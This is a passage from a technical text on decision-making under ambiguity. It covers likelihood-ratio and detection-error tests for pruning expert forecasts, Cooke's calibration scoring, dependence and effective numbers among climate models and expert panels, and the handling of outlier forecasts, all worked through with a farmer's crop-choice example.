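If the candidates make claims about something that recurs, the decision maker can check them against the record. Epstein and Schneider (2007), in *Learning Under Ambiguity*, do this with a likelihood-ratio test. The likelihood L of a theory is the probability it gave to the data that actually came in. The decision maker keeps a theory if

L(theory) ≥ α × L(best theory in the set)

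Here α is a strictness setting greater than 0 and at most 1, unrelated to the α in alpha-maxmin. At α = 1, only the best-fitting theory remains.

Suppose the farmer treats the three forecasts as fixed chances, treats the seasons as independent, and sets α at 0.1:

| Seasons so far | L of A (10%) | L of B (20%) | L of C (50%) | C's L divided by the best L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 wet | 0.729 | 0.512 | 0.125 | 0.17 |
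| 4 wet | 0.656 | 0.410 | 0.063 | 0.095 |
| 4 wet, then 1 dry | 0.066 | 0.082 | 0.031 | 0.38 |
| 16 wet and 4 dry | 0.0000185 | 0.0000450 | 0.00000095 | 0.021 |

After the fourth wet season, C falls below the cut-off, and a maxmin farmer switches from sorghum to maize. After one dry season, C passes again and the farmer goes back to sorghum. This can happen because Epstein and Schneider apply the test to the whole record every time, so a theory that fails one year may pass the next. Four seasons is also very little evidence, since even if C is right, the first four will all be wet one time in sixteen.

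After twenty seasons, four of them dry, the case against C is much stronger. C fails at α = 0.1 and at 0.05, but passes at 0.01. A standard test at the 5 percent level corresponds to an α of about 0.15 in large samples, which gives some guidance. But that convention wasn't designed for a choice in which the farmer loses a crop if C is wrongly excluded.

The table also assumes that the chance of drought stays the same, but Epstein and Schneider are mostly interested in cases where something keeps changing. In one of their examples, balls are drawn from a series of urns, each with five balls. A coin toss at the start fixes the color of one ball for all the urns. A different administrator chooses the other four balls in each urn and must include at least one black and one white. After many draws, an observer who sees black more than half the time becomes almost certain that the fixed ball is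 black. But the next urn may still hold two, three or four black balls, so the chance of drawing black could still be anywhere between 40 and 80 percent, no matter how many draws the observer has seen.

Past data can therefore narrow the set only for features that stay fixed, and someone must decide in advance which those are. Epstein and Schneider take the division between fixed and changing features as given. If rainfall in the farmer's region is shifting as the climate warms, twenty mostly wet seasons are weak evidence against C's forecast for next year. The same problem arises when climate scientists weight models by how well they reproduce past temperatures.

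Heyen (2014) found that discarding theories after seeing the data can make a maxmin chooser prefer the more ambiguous bet. Suppose two urns each contain either 40 or 60 percent black balls. A fair coin decided which kind the first urn is, and nobody knows how the second was filled. Six draws from each urn all come up black. For the first urn, Bayes' rule puts the chance of another black ball at about 58 percent, because the urn could still be the 40 percent kind. For the second, the likelihood of the 40 percent theory is only 0.088 times that of the 60 percent theory, so the chooser discards it at α = 0.1. That leaves a 60 percent chance of black, so the chooser prefers to bet on black from the second urn, despite knowing less about it. Heyen offers two modifications that avoid this.

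*Bayesian learning with multiple priors and non-vanishing ambiguity* changes the test by replacing the likelihood with an expected log-likelihood, so that several priors can survive even an endless record from a single unchanging urn. Suleymanov (2025), in *Robust Maximum Likelihood Updating*, uses a much stricter test. He models people who keep only the priors that made the observed event most likely, then choose the one closest to their original best guess. Ellsberg's urn has 30 red balls, and suppose that at least 20 of the other 60 are blue and at least 10 are green. Someone whose best guess is 40 blue and 20 green learns that the ball drawn isn't green. Bayes' rule gives a 43 percent chance that it's red, but someone in Suleymanov's model assumes that the urn held as many blue balls as possible, 50, and arrives at 37.5 percent. Suleymanov uses the model to explain common errors, such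 as neglecting base rates, which is a good reason not to set α close to 1.

### Telling a candidate apart from a benchmark

The economists Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent use a related measure, the detection-error probability. The analyst picks a benchmark model and imagines many records as long as the real one, half generated by the benchmark and half by the candidate. For each record, the analyst guesses that it came from whichever model fits it better. The detection-error probability is the share of wrong guesses:

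D = ½ × Pr(candidate fits better, if the benchmark is true) + ½ × Pr(benchmark fits better, if the candidate is true)

If the two models are identical, D is 50 percent, and it approaches zero as they become easier to tell apart. The analyst guards against every candidate whose D is above some cut-off, such as 10 or 20 percent. The idea is that a sensible person should worry about alternatives that could easily have gone undetected in the available data.

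Suppose the farmer takes B's 20 percent as the benchmark and has ten seasons of records. C fits better than B if at least four of the ten are dry. The chance of that is 12 percent if B is right, and the chance of fewer than four dry seasons is 17 percent if C is right, so D is about 15 percent. C is admitted with a 10 percent cut-off but not with a 20 percent one. With twenty seasons, D falls to 7 percent and C is excluded under either cut-off. A is much closer to B, so its D is still 26 percent after twenty seasons.

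This calculation uses only the number of seasons, not the farmer's actual weather. That suits Hansen and Sargent's purpose, which is to decide how much error to allow for around a benchmark that already fits the data. The method is less suited to choosing among rival experts, because the result depends heavily on the benchmark. With twenty seasons, a 10 percent cut-off and B as the benchmark, the set is A and B, and the farmer plants maize. If C is the benchmark instead, A and B both fail, and the farmer plants sorghum on C's advice alone. The method also needs candidates that assign probabilities to whole records of data, which a model may do but an expert with one forecast for 2050 does not.

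### Staying close to the average

Athanassoglou and Bosetti's method needs no past data. It keeps every expert on the list but limits how far the decision maker can lean toward any of them. If there are N experts and expert i has weight p_i, the decision maker considers every set of weights that satisfies

√[sum over i of (p_i − 1/N)²] ≤ b

At b = 0, only the equal-weight average is allowed. As b grows, the weights can move further from equality, until a single expert can have all the weight. Athanassoglou and Bosetti then apply alpha-maxmin to the resulting averages.

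In the pure worst-case version, the farmer uses the plain average at b = 0 and plants maize. At the maximum b, about 0.82 for three experts, the farmer uses ordinary maxmin and plants sorghum. The farmer switches crops at about b = 0.40, where the rule allows C up to 66 percent of the weight.

Athanassoglou and Bosetti show that b also caps the total weight of any group. A group of k of the N experts can have a total weight of at most k/N + b × √[k(N − k)/N], or 1 if that is smaller. They see this cap as a safeguard against outliers and too much influence for one group. The cap works better for individuals than for camps. With their fourteen solar experts and b = 0.2, no individual can have more than 26 percent of the weight, but a camp of seven can have 87 percent.

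The method can go badly wrong when the experts hold incompatible views. Athanassoglou and Bosetti give an example, which they credit to a referee, in which one expert thinks a container of water is freezing, another thinks it is boiling, and one of them must be right. A small b produces a range of forecasts in which the water is tepid, which both experts rule out. Athanassoglou and Bosetti recommend either making b large enough to include each expert's view unmixed or using another method. The danger is greatest when the experts belong to camps that disagree about how the world works, because averaging their views may produce one that nobody holds.

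They say there may be no single correct value for b, and recommend trying a reasonable range. This worked well in the solar study, where doubling the research budget looked worthwhile even after allowing for the experts' disagreement, and raising it by half was probably always worse than one of the other two options. But trying different values of b can't reveal a badly chosen list, because the starting point is the average of whoever is on it.

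### Scoring experts on questions with known answers

Roger Cooke's classical model tests the experts themselves. Each expert answers the question of interest and a set of calibration questions from the same field. The analyst knows the answers to the calibration questions but the experts don't, often because the data are still unpublished. Researchers have used the model in a World Health Organization study of foodborne disease and to forecast sea level rise.

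For every question, the expert gives three values: one that the truth has a 5 percent chance of falling below, one with a 50 percent chance and one with a 95 percent chance. These divide the possible answers into four intervals. If the expert is well calibrated, the true answers should fall into them in proportions of about 5, 45, 45 and 5 percent. De Nooy sets out how to score the difference. With M questions, expected proportions p₁ to p₄ and observed proportions s₁ to s₄, the analyst calculates

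2M × sum over the four intervals of s × ln(s/p)

and looks the result up in a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by luck.

A second score, for information, is higher when the expert's ranges are narrow. Each expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores, but anyone whose calibration score is below a cut-off, often 0.05, gets a weight of zero. Unlike trimming, which removes the most extreme opinions, the cut-off can exclude an expert whose forecast is in the middle of the group.

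With few questions, a poorly calibrated expert can pass the cut-off. Suppose an expert answers ten questions and the truth falls outside the expert's 90 percent range four times, twice on each side. The other six true values are split evenly above and below the expert's middle estimates. A good expert should miss about once, but the formula still gives this one a passing calibration score of about 0.10. With twenty questions and the same proportions, the score is 0.006, which is a clear fail.

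Differences between scores above the 0.05 cut-off can also mislead. De Nooy compares two experts who give nearly identical answers to ten questions, but the first gets four of them exactly right with the middle value. The first expert scores 0.39 and the second 0.83, because the scoring method counts an exact hit as falling in the lower half of the range, which makes the first expert seem to guess too high. De Nooy advises comparing experts by whether they pass 0.05 and not treating every difference in scores as a difference in calibration.

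An expert's information score depends on who else is in the group. The analyst measures each expert's ranges against a common interval that runs from the lowest value anyone gives to the highest, plus a margin. An expert with a very wide range widens this interval and raises everyone else's information score, which reduces the relative differences between their scores. So even an expert who gets zero weight can shift the weights of the others.

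The best evidence for the method comes from cross-validation, in which researchers set the weights using some of the calibration questions and then score the combined forecast on the rest. Abigail Colson and Roger Cooke did this for 33 studies from 2006 to 2015 in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (2017). When they scored the forecasts on the same questions they had used to set the weights, performance weighting beat equal weighting in all but one study. That comparison is biased toward performance weighting, an objection the decision analyst Robert Clemen had raised in 2008. When they set the weights with 80 percent of the questions and scored the forecasts on the rest, performance weighting still did better in 26 of the 33 studies. If the two methods were equally good, a result like that would happen about one time in a thousand.

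But performance weighting won on the combined score by producing narrower forecasts. On the held-out questions, its forecasts were about twice as informative as the equal-weighted ones, while their calibration score was only about 75 percent as high. That trade is good for many purposes, but someone building a set of priors for a cautious rule may not want it, since the point of keeping several priors is to avoid being too sure.

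The evidence also concerns a single averaged forecast. Maxmin doesn't use the weights, so it would take only the list of experts with a weight above zero from Cooke's method. Colson and Cooke's results don't show that this list is a good one. De Nooy's analysis of 49 studies provides slightly more direct evidence. She removed experts and questions and measured how much the calibration of the combined forecast changed. Results were more stable in studies with more experts. Having more questions also helped under some versions of the weighting, but there was no clear trend under others. Excluding an expert because of their score is therefore riskiest when the panel is small.

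### Arbitrary cut-offs and missing records

All these tests replace an argument about C with an argument about a number. For a maxmin farmer with twenty seasons of records, four of them dry, C's forecast leads to sorghum under these settings:

| Test | Settings that lead to sorghum |
|---|---|
| Likelihood ratio | α of 0.021 or lower |
| Detection error, with B as the benchmark | Cut-off of 7 percent or lower |
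| Distance from equal weights | b above 0.40 |

The rainfall record can't determine whether α should be 0.05 or 0.01. Choosing α is still better than arguing about C directly, because the farmer can fix the number before seeing how it affects the crop, use the same number for every candidate, and publish it. But a farmer who already knows the forecasts can work out the table above and pick a test that gives the result they want, so a test chosen that late provides almost no protection.

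Events that have never happened are harder to handle. Suppose one expert puts the chance of a certain catastrophe at 1 in 1,000 per year and another puts it at 1 in 10,000. After a century without one, the first expert's likelihood is 0.905 and the second's is 0.990, a ratio of 0.91, so both easily pass. Excluding the first expert at α = 0.1 would take about 2,560 years without a catastrophe. The detection-error probability for a century of data is 46 percent, so using the record to tell the two experts apart is barely better than tossing a coin.

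Far more extreme forecasts also pass. After the same century without a catastrophe, an expert who forecasts a 2 percent chance per year passes at α = 0.1, as does one who forecasts 1 in 100,000. Their forecasts differ by a factor of 2,000, and under maxmin the higher one becomes the binding prior for any option that leaves people exposed to the catastrophe. When past data provide little evidence about the risk, these tests admit nearly every expert, and the most alarming forecast on the original list can determine the decision.

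Cooke's method does give such experts different scores, because it tests them on other questions. A volcanologist can be well calibrated on last year's small eruptions, but we can only assume that this skill carries over to an eruption larger than any on record, because the calibration questions can't check it. We can still examine the reasoning behind each forecast, including what would have to happen for the catastrophe to occur and which of those steps anyone has observed. Analysts in seismic hazard studies rely on this kind of judgment when they assess whether a model is technically defensible.

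## Counting related climate models and like-minded experts

A climate model and a near-copy of it will pass or fail these tests together, because they make nearly the same predictions. Testing candidates one at a time therefore doesn't show how many independent candidates the final list contains. Climate scientists have studied this problem since the 2000s, because their collections contain many related models.

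### How related models end up in one collection

Römer and colleagues took their 31 models from the sixth round of CMIP, which accepts simulations from any institution with the resources and interest to contribute. Nobody designs the collection to cover the plausible ways of modeling the climate. In 2007 Claudia Tebaldi and Reto Knutti called such a collection an "ensemble of opportunity", a name that Abramowitz, Herger and colleagues describe as optimistic in *Model dependence in multi-model climate ensembles* (2019).

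Some institutions submit several versions of one model, which may differ only in resolution or one component. Others build on another institution's code. In CMIP6, for example, a German model and a Chinese one both use an atmosphere component from the Max Planck Institute's model. Even groups that write their own code read the same papers, use the same approximations for processes such as cloud formation, and adjust their models to match the same observations.

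In *Climate model code genealogy and its relation to climate feedbacks and sensitivity*, Kuma, Bender and Jönsson (2022) traced the ancestry of 167 models, 114 of which took part in the third, fifth or sixth round of CMIP. They focused on the code for the atmosphere, which causes most of the disagreement about future warming. The three largest families accounted for about half of the model versions in CMIP3 and CMIP5, and about 70 percent in CMIP6.

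The size of a model family depends heavily on who can get the code. The largest family descends from an American model with public code, and the next largest descends from a European weather model that many centers can license. Models with private code have few descendants outside their own institution. A large family is therefore weak evidence that its approach is better.

Deciding where one family ends also takes judgment. The two largest families share an ancestor from the 1980s, but Kuma and colleagues treated them as separate because the two split early and have grown large and diverse. Their 2022 draft has 14 families, and a revised version, Kuma (2023), has 12 main ones.

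### What it means for two models to be independent

One way to define independence is by ancestry, which an analyst can establish before seeing any results. But shared code matters only where the science is unsettled. Abramowitz and colleagues point out that two models may both solve the standard equations of fluid motion, as they should. Models with shared ancestry also don't always behave alike. In CMIP6, all the models in the British HadAM family have above-average climate sensitivity, while those in the large American family are spread widely around the average.

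Another approach is to compare the models' errors and treat two models as related if they are too warm or too wet in the same places. Using errors instead of raw output avoids penalizing two models for both being right. It is hard to decide how much correlation to expect from unrelated models. If reality were fully predictable and the models scattered around it at random, their errors would have a correlation of zero.

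The climate is partly chaotic, so the observed record may be only one of many histories that could have happened. Suppose each model's output is another draw from the same range of histories. Each model's error is then its own draw minus the observed one. Because the observed draw enters every error, any two errors have a correlation of 0.5, even if the modelers shared no code. Abramowitz and colleagues cite two studies that propose 0.5, not zero, as the benchmark for independent models.

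Annan and Hargreaves (2017), in *On the meaning of independence in climate science*, start from the definition in probability theory. A and B are independent if learning B leaves the probability of A unchanged:

P(A given B) = P(A)

To apply this to models, we have to decide what the analyst already knows. Someone who had never seen a climate model could learn a lot about the second one from the first. Annan and Hargreaves therefore assume that the analyst already knows how the ensemble as a whole behaves. Two models are then independent if learning the output of one, and which model produced it, doesn't help the analyst predict the output of the other.

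The test used 25 simulations from CMIP3, including nine pairs that each came from a single institute. The task was to pick out one model's map from 24 unlabeled ones. A blind guess gives the right map a probability of about 4 percent. Someone who had seen the output of another model from the same institute, and favored maps similar to it, would give the right map about 9 percent on average. Models from the same institute are therefore not independent by this definition.

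Under this definition, two models that share code are independent for an analyst who doesn't know they share it, because that analyst has no reason to expect them to be similar. Annan and Hargreaves accept this strange consequence. A better-informed analyst will count fewer independent models on the same list. The definition also makes no reference to the real climate, so a whole ensemble can be independent in this sense and still be wrong in the same direction.

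### How many models there effectively are

The effective number of models is the number of independent models that would carry as much information as a set of related ones. Pennell and Reichler (2010), in *On the Number of Effective Climate Models*, estimated it for 24 CMIP3 models. They compared each model with observations from 1979 to 1999 for 35 quantities, such as rainfall, cloud cover and wind, and mapped the errors. They then subtracted the error pattern the models shared and calculated the correlation between every pair of the remaining maps.

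The table of correlations has 24 eigenvalues, λ₁ to λ₂₄, which show how far the maps vary along separate patterns. The effective number is

M = (sum of λ)² / (sum of λ²)

If the maps are uncorrelated, every eigenvalue is 1 and M is 24. If all the maps are identical, only one eigenvalue is nonzero and M is 1. Pennell and Reichler got about 7.5 with this method and about 9 with another. When they left the common error in, the first method gave only three to four. That lower figure is more relevant to someone who fears that all the models share the same errors.

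They estimated that a twenty-fifth model would add only 1 to 1.5 percent more information, compared with about 4 percent if the models were independent. To check how much of the similarity came from models developed at the same center, they removed six models that had close siblings, which raised the effective number by less than 10 percent. Most of the similarity therefore extends across the whole field, so removing obvious duplicates will not get rid of it.

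The estimate also depends on what the analyst measures, ranging from about 3 to about 15 for single quantities. All of these estimates describe errors in the recent average climate, not in projections.

Annan and Hargreaves object to treating an effective number as a count of independent estimates. If the CMIP3 models amounted to eight independent estimates scattered evenly around the truth, the chance that all eight would be too high or all eight too low would be 1 in 128. The models' full range for climate sensitivity, 2.1 to 4.4°C, would then contain the true value with more than 99 percent probability. Annan and Hargreaves find this much too confident, given the limitations that all climate models share.

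The problem is the assumption that the models scatter around the truth. If the true value is instead one more draw from the distribution that produced the eight models, each of the nine values has a 1/9 chance of being the highest and a 1/9 chance of being the lowest. The truth therefore falls outside the models' range with probability 2/9, or about 22 percent. This still assumes that the models share no bias.

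### A weight for fit and independence

Reto Knutti, Lukas Brunner and others have developed a formula that gives each model a weight based on both its fit with observations and its similarity to other models. Brunner, Pendergrass and colleagues (2020), in *Reduced global warming from CMIP6 projections when weighting models by performance*, applied it to 33 CMIP6 models. The weight of model i is

w_i = exp[−(D_i/σ_D)²] / (1 + sum over j ≠ i of exp[−(S_ij/σ_S)²])

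D_i is the distance between the model's output and the observations. The numerator is 1 for a perfect fit and falls toward zero as the distance grows. The constant σ_D sets how quickly it falls, so a small σ_D gives nearly all the weight to a few models.

S_ij is the distance between model i and model j. An exact copy adds 1 to the denominator and a very different model adds almost nothing, so the denominator roughly counts the model and its copies. The constant σ_S sets how close two models must be to count as related. The independence part has no effect if σ_S is so small that every model counts as unique, or so large that every model counts as a copy of all the others.

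Brunner and colleagues used 0.43 for σ_D and 0.54 for σ_S. Suppose there are three models. Two are exact copies that project 5°C of warming, and the third is very different and projects 3°C. The copies are 0.7 from the observations and the third model is 0.5 from them. After rescaling so that the weights add up to 100 percent, the results are:

| Weighting | Each copy | Third model | Average warming |
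|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 33% | 33% | 4.3°C |
| Independence only | 25% | 50% | 4.0°C |
| Fit only | 18% | 65% | 3.7°C |
| Fit and independence | 11% | 79% | 3.4°C |

If models are weighted by independence alone, the two copies together count as one model. Two versions 0.3 apart would together count as slightly more than one, because each would add 0.73 instead of 1 to the other's denominator.

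As models improve they should become more alike, and the formula could then penalize them for agreeing on the right answer. Earlier versions made this problem worse by using the same data to measure fit and similarity. Brunner and colleagues judged similarity by maps of average temperature and air pressure, and fit mainly by other features, such as variability and the warming trend.

They tested the independence part of the formula by adding duplicates. When they entered one run of a Japanese model, MIROC6, as a new model, the original's weight fell by almost half, and no other model's weight changed. When they did the same with a model from the Max Planck Institute, its weight fell by only about 20 percent, because the formula had already discounted it for its relatives. If a model already had three exact copies, for example, adding another would raise the denominator from 4 to 5 and cut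 the model's weight by 20 percent. Several known relatives of the Max Planck model also lost weight, as they should have, but so did another Japanese model with no obvious connection to it.

In a scenario with very high emissions, the weights lowered average projected warming by the end of the century, relative to 1995–2014, from 4.1 to 3.7°C. The range that should contain the outcome with 66 percent probability narrowed by 13 percent, to 3.1–4.6°C. Brunner and colleagues attribute the lower average to the fit weights, because several of the hottest models matched past observations poorly. The drop therefore doesn't measure how much duplication had distorted the original average.

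Annan and Hargreaves propose a simpler correction that does not account for fit. In their data, the best prediction of a model with a sibling lay a fraction c, about 40 percent, of the way from the ensemble average to that sibling. Each member of the pair gets a weight of 1/(1 + c), which is about 0.7 when c is 0.4 and exactly one half for identical copies. Annan and Hargreaves expect such weights to have little effect on the average's accuracy unless near-copies dominate the ensemble.

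Duplication can still greatly affect the estimate of a particular quantity if the large families have unusual values for it. Average climate sensitivity was 0.47°C higher in CMIP6 than in CMIP5. When Kuma and colleagues divided the weight among branches of the models' family tree, the gap shrank to 0.06°C. Merrifield, Brunner and colleagues (2023), in *Climate model Selection by Independence, Performance, and Spread (ClimSIPS v1.0.1)*, grouped models by output instead of code. Giving each family equal weight lowered the median sensitivity in CMIP6 by 0.43°C.

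These two results agree well, considering how differently the researchers defined a family. But a smaller gap between CMIP5 and CMIP6 doesn't prove that the weights are right, because the newer models may really be more sensitive. Kuma and colleagues' weights widened the gap between CMIP5 and CMIP6 in the initial warming influence of doubling carbon dioxide.

### Choosing a subset and testing the choice

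An analyst can also drop related models instead of weighting them. This is common in regional studies, which often can't run dozens of models. For general use, Abramowitz and colleagues recommend "institutional democracy", or one model from each institution. They also recommend removing near-copies submitted by different institutions and keeping clearly different models from the same institution.

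Without these adjustments, grouping models by institution can be a poor substitute for grouping them by code. Kuma and colleagues compared CMIP5 and CMIP6 on six climate feedbacks, the processes that amplify or dampen warming. Weighting models by code reduced the typical difference between the two ensembles by about 45 percent, but weighting institutions equally increased it.

Abramowitz and colleagues cite work in which averaging only the models that best fit the past sometimes did worse than averaging a random subset, because good models are often related to each other. Reifen and Toumi (2009), in *Climate projections*, found no evidence that any subset predicted significantly better than the full ensemble.

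Merrifield and colleagues let users decide how much priority to give independence, fit and a wide spread of outcomes, and then find the three to five models that best match those priorities. Someone building a set for maxmin would give spread a high priority. Because maxmin ignores weights, dropping a model can change the choice even though reducing its weight would not.

Abramowitz and colleagues advise against weighting or selecting models unless the analyst has tested the choice on data not used to make it. For example, the analyst can set the weights using one part of the historical record and check them against another. But good observations often cover 60 years or less, and the future may differ from both parts.

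The other test treats a model as if it were the real world:

1. Remove one model from the ensemble and treat its past output as the observations.
2. Use that past output to weight or select the remaining models.
3. Compare their projections with the removed model's own future, which the analyst already knows.
4. Repeat with each model in turn.

When a climate model stands in for reality to test a weighting method, the analyst must first remove its obvious duplicates from the models being weighted. A duplicate would predict the stand-in's future almost perfectly and make the test too easy. Brunner and colleagues used 27 CMIP5 models as stand-ins and excluded their direct successors in CMIP6. Weighting the remaining CMIP6 models typically improved the projections by 12 to 22 percent, but made them worse in about 15 percent of cases. In the worst case, the stand-in's past led the method to give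 more weight to cooler projections, but the stand-in then warmed more than the unweighted average.

This kind of test can also show which past data are useful for choosing models. In a study that Abramowitz and colleagues describe, subsets of models chosen to match average past temperatures also did well in the simulated future. Subsets chosen to match the past temperature trend fitted the past well but did not keep that advantage in the future. Even a method that passes the test may fail in reality, because the model that stands in for the real world shares any mistake common to all the models.

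### What dependence does to the decision

Under the plain average and the smooth rule, duplicates take weight from the other forecasts, which is how a second copy of B's forecast changed the farmer's crop. Splitting one share between the copies reverses this. If each copy of B gets a sixth of the weight, C keeps its third and the smooth rule selects sorghum again. For models that are only partly related, the analyst can use independence weights as the second-order weights μ(p).

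Maxmin and min-max regret need no such correction, because a copy can't change a minimum or a maximum. But they don't protect against a mistake shared by every member of the set. Suppose the farmer consults only A and B, who put the chance of drought at 10 and 20 percent. Maxmin selects maize, by 80 to 61. But both experts relied on the same rainfall record, which covers an unusually wet period, and the correct figures would have been 30 and 40 percent. With those figures, maxmin selects sorghum, by 63 to 60. Adding ten more experts who use the same record and give answers between 10 and 20 percent would not reveal the problem.

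The effective number of models gives a rough idea of this exposure. If reality is another draw from the same distribution as n independent models, the chance that it turns out worse than every model predicts is 1/(n + 1). That is 4 percent for 24 models, 11 percent for eight and 25 percent for three. Someone who treats 24 listed models as independent may therefore badly underestimate the chance of an outcome beyond all of them. If all the models are biased toward optimism, the true chance is even higher.

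### Experts who learned from the same sources

Expert panels are usually ensembles of opportunity too, since they consist of people whom the organizers know and who agree to take part. Suppose n experts estimate the same quantity. Their errors all have variance σ², and the correlation between any two is ρ. The variance of the error in their average is then

σ² × [1 + (n − 1)ρ] / n

With independent experts it would be σ²/n. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of experts:

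n_eff = n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

| Experts on the panel | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.6 | 2.3 | 1.7 |
| 20 | 6.9 | 3.0 | 1.9 |
| 100 | 9.2 | 3.3 | 2.0 |
| No limit | 10 | 3.3 | 2 |

If the experts' errors have a pairwise correlation ρ of 0.3, twenty experts are equivalent to about three independent ones, and adding more experts with the same correlation can't raise this above 1/ρ, or about 3.3. A twenty-first expert like the others raises the effective number from 2.99 to 3.00, while one whose errors are unrelated to theirs raises it to 3.99, if the analyst weights the experts to minimize the variance of the combined estimate.

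This formula measures how precise an average is, so its results aren't comparable with Pennell and Reichler's. When every pair of models has the same correlation ρ, Pennell and Reichler's formula for n models simplifies to n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ²]. For 24 models and a correlation of 0.5, it gives 3.6, while the formula for averages gives 1.9. An effective number is therefore ambiguous unless its definition is given.

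Estimating ρ for real experts is hard. If the panel has answered calibration questions, as in Cooke's method, the analyst can check whether two experts tend to miss in the same direction. But with ten questions, an observed correlation of 0.3 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.4 to 0.8. Pooling many pairs helps, though every pair's estimate depends on the same few questions.

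A high correlation also doesn't prove that the experts learned from each other. When an unforeseeable event makes the true answer unusually high, everyone guesses too low. The same effect gives unrelated climate models correlated errors. In such cases the formula still correctly describes the precision of the average, but recruiting people from different backgrounds won't help much.

The organizers can also build a family tree of the experts by asking each one where they trained, whom they have worked with, and which data and models they used for this answer. Annan and Hargreaves's test applies directly to experts. If one expert's answer helps to predict a former colleague's, even after taking the whole panel's answers into account, the two are not independent.

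The climate evidence suggests that family trees don't capture all the similarity among models. Removing models from the same center barely changed Pennell and Reichler's estimate, because most of the similarity was common to the whole field. By analogy, sorting experts by employer or supervisor may miss assumptions that everyone in a discipline learned from the same textbooks. Someone from a neighboring discipline may add more than another specialist, if they know enough about the question.

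Counting is hardest when the camps are unequal. Suppose a panel has 18 experts from one camp and two from another. Errors have a correlation of 0.3 within each camp and none between camps, and neither camp is biased. The effective number depends on how much weight the larger camp gets:

| How the analyst divides the weight | Larger camp's share | Effective number |
|---|---|---|
| Equally among experts | 90% | 3.6 |
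| Equally between camps | 50% | 4.0 |
| To minimize the variance | 66% | 4.5 |

Giving each camp one vote works better here than giving each expert one, though it gives the two-person camp slightly too much weight. The calculation makes sense only if the camps can be meaningfully averaged, which may not be possible when they hold incompatible theories. Maxmin doesn't require counting experts, but it requires each camp's most pessimistic credible forecast for each option, and a camp with only two people on the panel may not have supplied it.

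## Outliers: exclusion, trimming and epsilon-contamination

Nine experts put the chance of a catastrophe at 1 percent, and a tenth puts it at 30 percent. The catastrophe would cost 1,000, and a precaution that removes the risk costs 30. The precaution is worth buying only if the chance is above 3 percent, so the decision depends on how the buyer treats the tenth forecast.

| Method | Expected loss without the precaution | Buy the precaution? |
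|---|---|---|
| Average all ten forecasts | 39 | Yes |
| Drop the highest and lowest, then average | 10 | No |
| Maxmin over all ten | 300 | Yes |

A maxmin chooser buys the precaution if the tenth forecast is above 3 percent, while someone who averages all ten buys it only if that forecast is above 21 percent. Under the trimmed average, no single expert can change the decision, but two experts can. If a second expert also says 30 percent, trimming removes only one of the two high forecasts, and the remaining eight forecasts average 4.6 percent, which is above the 3 percent threshold.

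### When to exclude an outlier

An unusual forecast may come from a mistake or from knowledge that the others lack. In *Recommendations for Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis*, Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues (1997) call an expert an outlier only if the expert's interpretation is far from the rest of the panel's and the expert cannot support it with solid data or reasoning. They mention a past study in which one expert gave a probability of 1 to earthquakes of intensity XII, the top of the Modified Mercalli scale, throughout the northwestern United States.

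The tenth expert's 30 percent meets the first condition, but whether it meets the second depends on the expert's reasons. The study's leader and the other panel members judge those reasons, and they are the people the expert disagrees with. An expert with a real discovery could therefore fail the test if the panel found the evidence unconvincing.

Even after an expert fails, reducing their weight is awkward because the organizers chose every panel member as equally qualified. On a panel of five, the intensity XII expert has a fifth of the weight, and a leader who cuts that share seems to be imposing a scientific opinion. Budnitz and colleagues suggest asking how much of the scientific community the expert represents. If only one seismologist in a hundred would accept the view, it should get a weight of 1/100.

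With that weight on the tenth expert, the expected loss falls from 39 to 12.9, and the precaution isn't worth buying. A much smaller cut in the weight would lead to the same decision. If the organizers recruited nine more experts and all of them said 1 percent, the tenth expert's weight would fall to 1/19 and the expected loss to 25.3.

But a head count ignores how much the experts have in common. By the formula for like-minded experts, 99 people whose errors have a correlation of 0.3 provide about as much information as 3.3 independent people. If the dissenter's errors are unrelated to theirs, the dissenter's weight is about 23 percent when the weights are chosen to minimize the variance, which makes the expected loss 78. A weight of 1 percent is right for Budnitz and colleagues, who want a fair picture of what informed scientists think, but someone who wants the most accurate forecast may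 have good reason to give the dissenter more.

They also advise leaders not to bother reducing an expert's weight if it would barely change the result, which is usually the case when the expert's hazard estimate is unusually low. If the tenth expert had said one in a million, the average would have fallen only from 1 percent to 0.9 percent. This saves time and arguments, but it means experts with alarming estimates have to defend them, while experts with equally unsupported reassuring estimates do not. An unsupported low forecast does no harm under maxmin here because it isn't the binding prior, but it can matter under min-max regret, where it raises the regret of buying the precaution.

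### Trimmed averages

Trimming requires no judgment about anybody's reasons. The analyst decides in advance how many forecasts to drop from each end and averages the rest. Jose, Grushka-Cockayne and Lichtendahl (2014), in *Trimmed Opinion Pools and the Crowd's Calibration Problem*, recommend it as a way to correct the spread of a combined forecast. The plain average of several probability distributions, which statisticians call a linear opinion pool, has this variance:

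variance of the pool = average variance of the forecasts + variance of their means

Suppose five economists forecast inflation, each with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point, and their central forecasts are 2, 2.5, 3, 3.5 and 4 percent. The pool has a variance of 1 + 0.5, so its standard deviation is 1.22 points. As the central forecasts move further apart, the pool gets wider and tends to become underconfident, meaning its ranges contain the truth more often than they should. Dropping the forecasts of 2 and 4 percent reduces the standard deviation to 1.08 points.

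When forecasters are overconfident and too similar, the pool is instead too narrow. Jose and colleagues then recommend "interior trimming", which drops moderate forecasts and keeps the extreme ones. Dropping the economist who says 3 percent raises the standard deviation to 1.27. Among the ten experts, interior trimming might remove four of those who say 1 percent, which would raise the average from 3.9 to 5.8 percent. The case for dropping outliers therefore depends on the pool being too wide and doesn't require extreme forecasters to be worse than the others.

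Jose and colleagues tested trimming on the US and European Surveys of Professional Forecasters, in which economists regularly give probabilities for quantities such as inflation and growth, and found that trimmed pools can outperform the plain average. In a follow-up, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues tested trimming on random forests, a machine-learning method that averages the predictions of hundreds of decision trees. Each tree fits its training data too closely and is overconfident. Prediction ranges from the mean of the trees contained the truth too often, and ranges from the median contained it too rarely. A trimmed average lies between the two, and it significantly improved accuracy on several well-known data sets.

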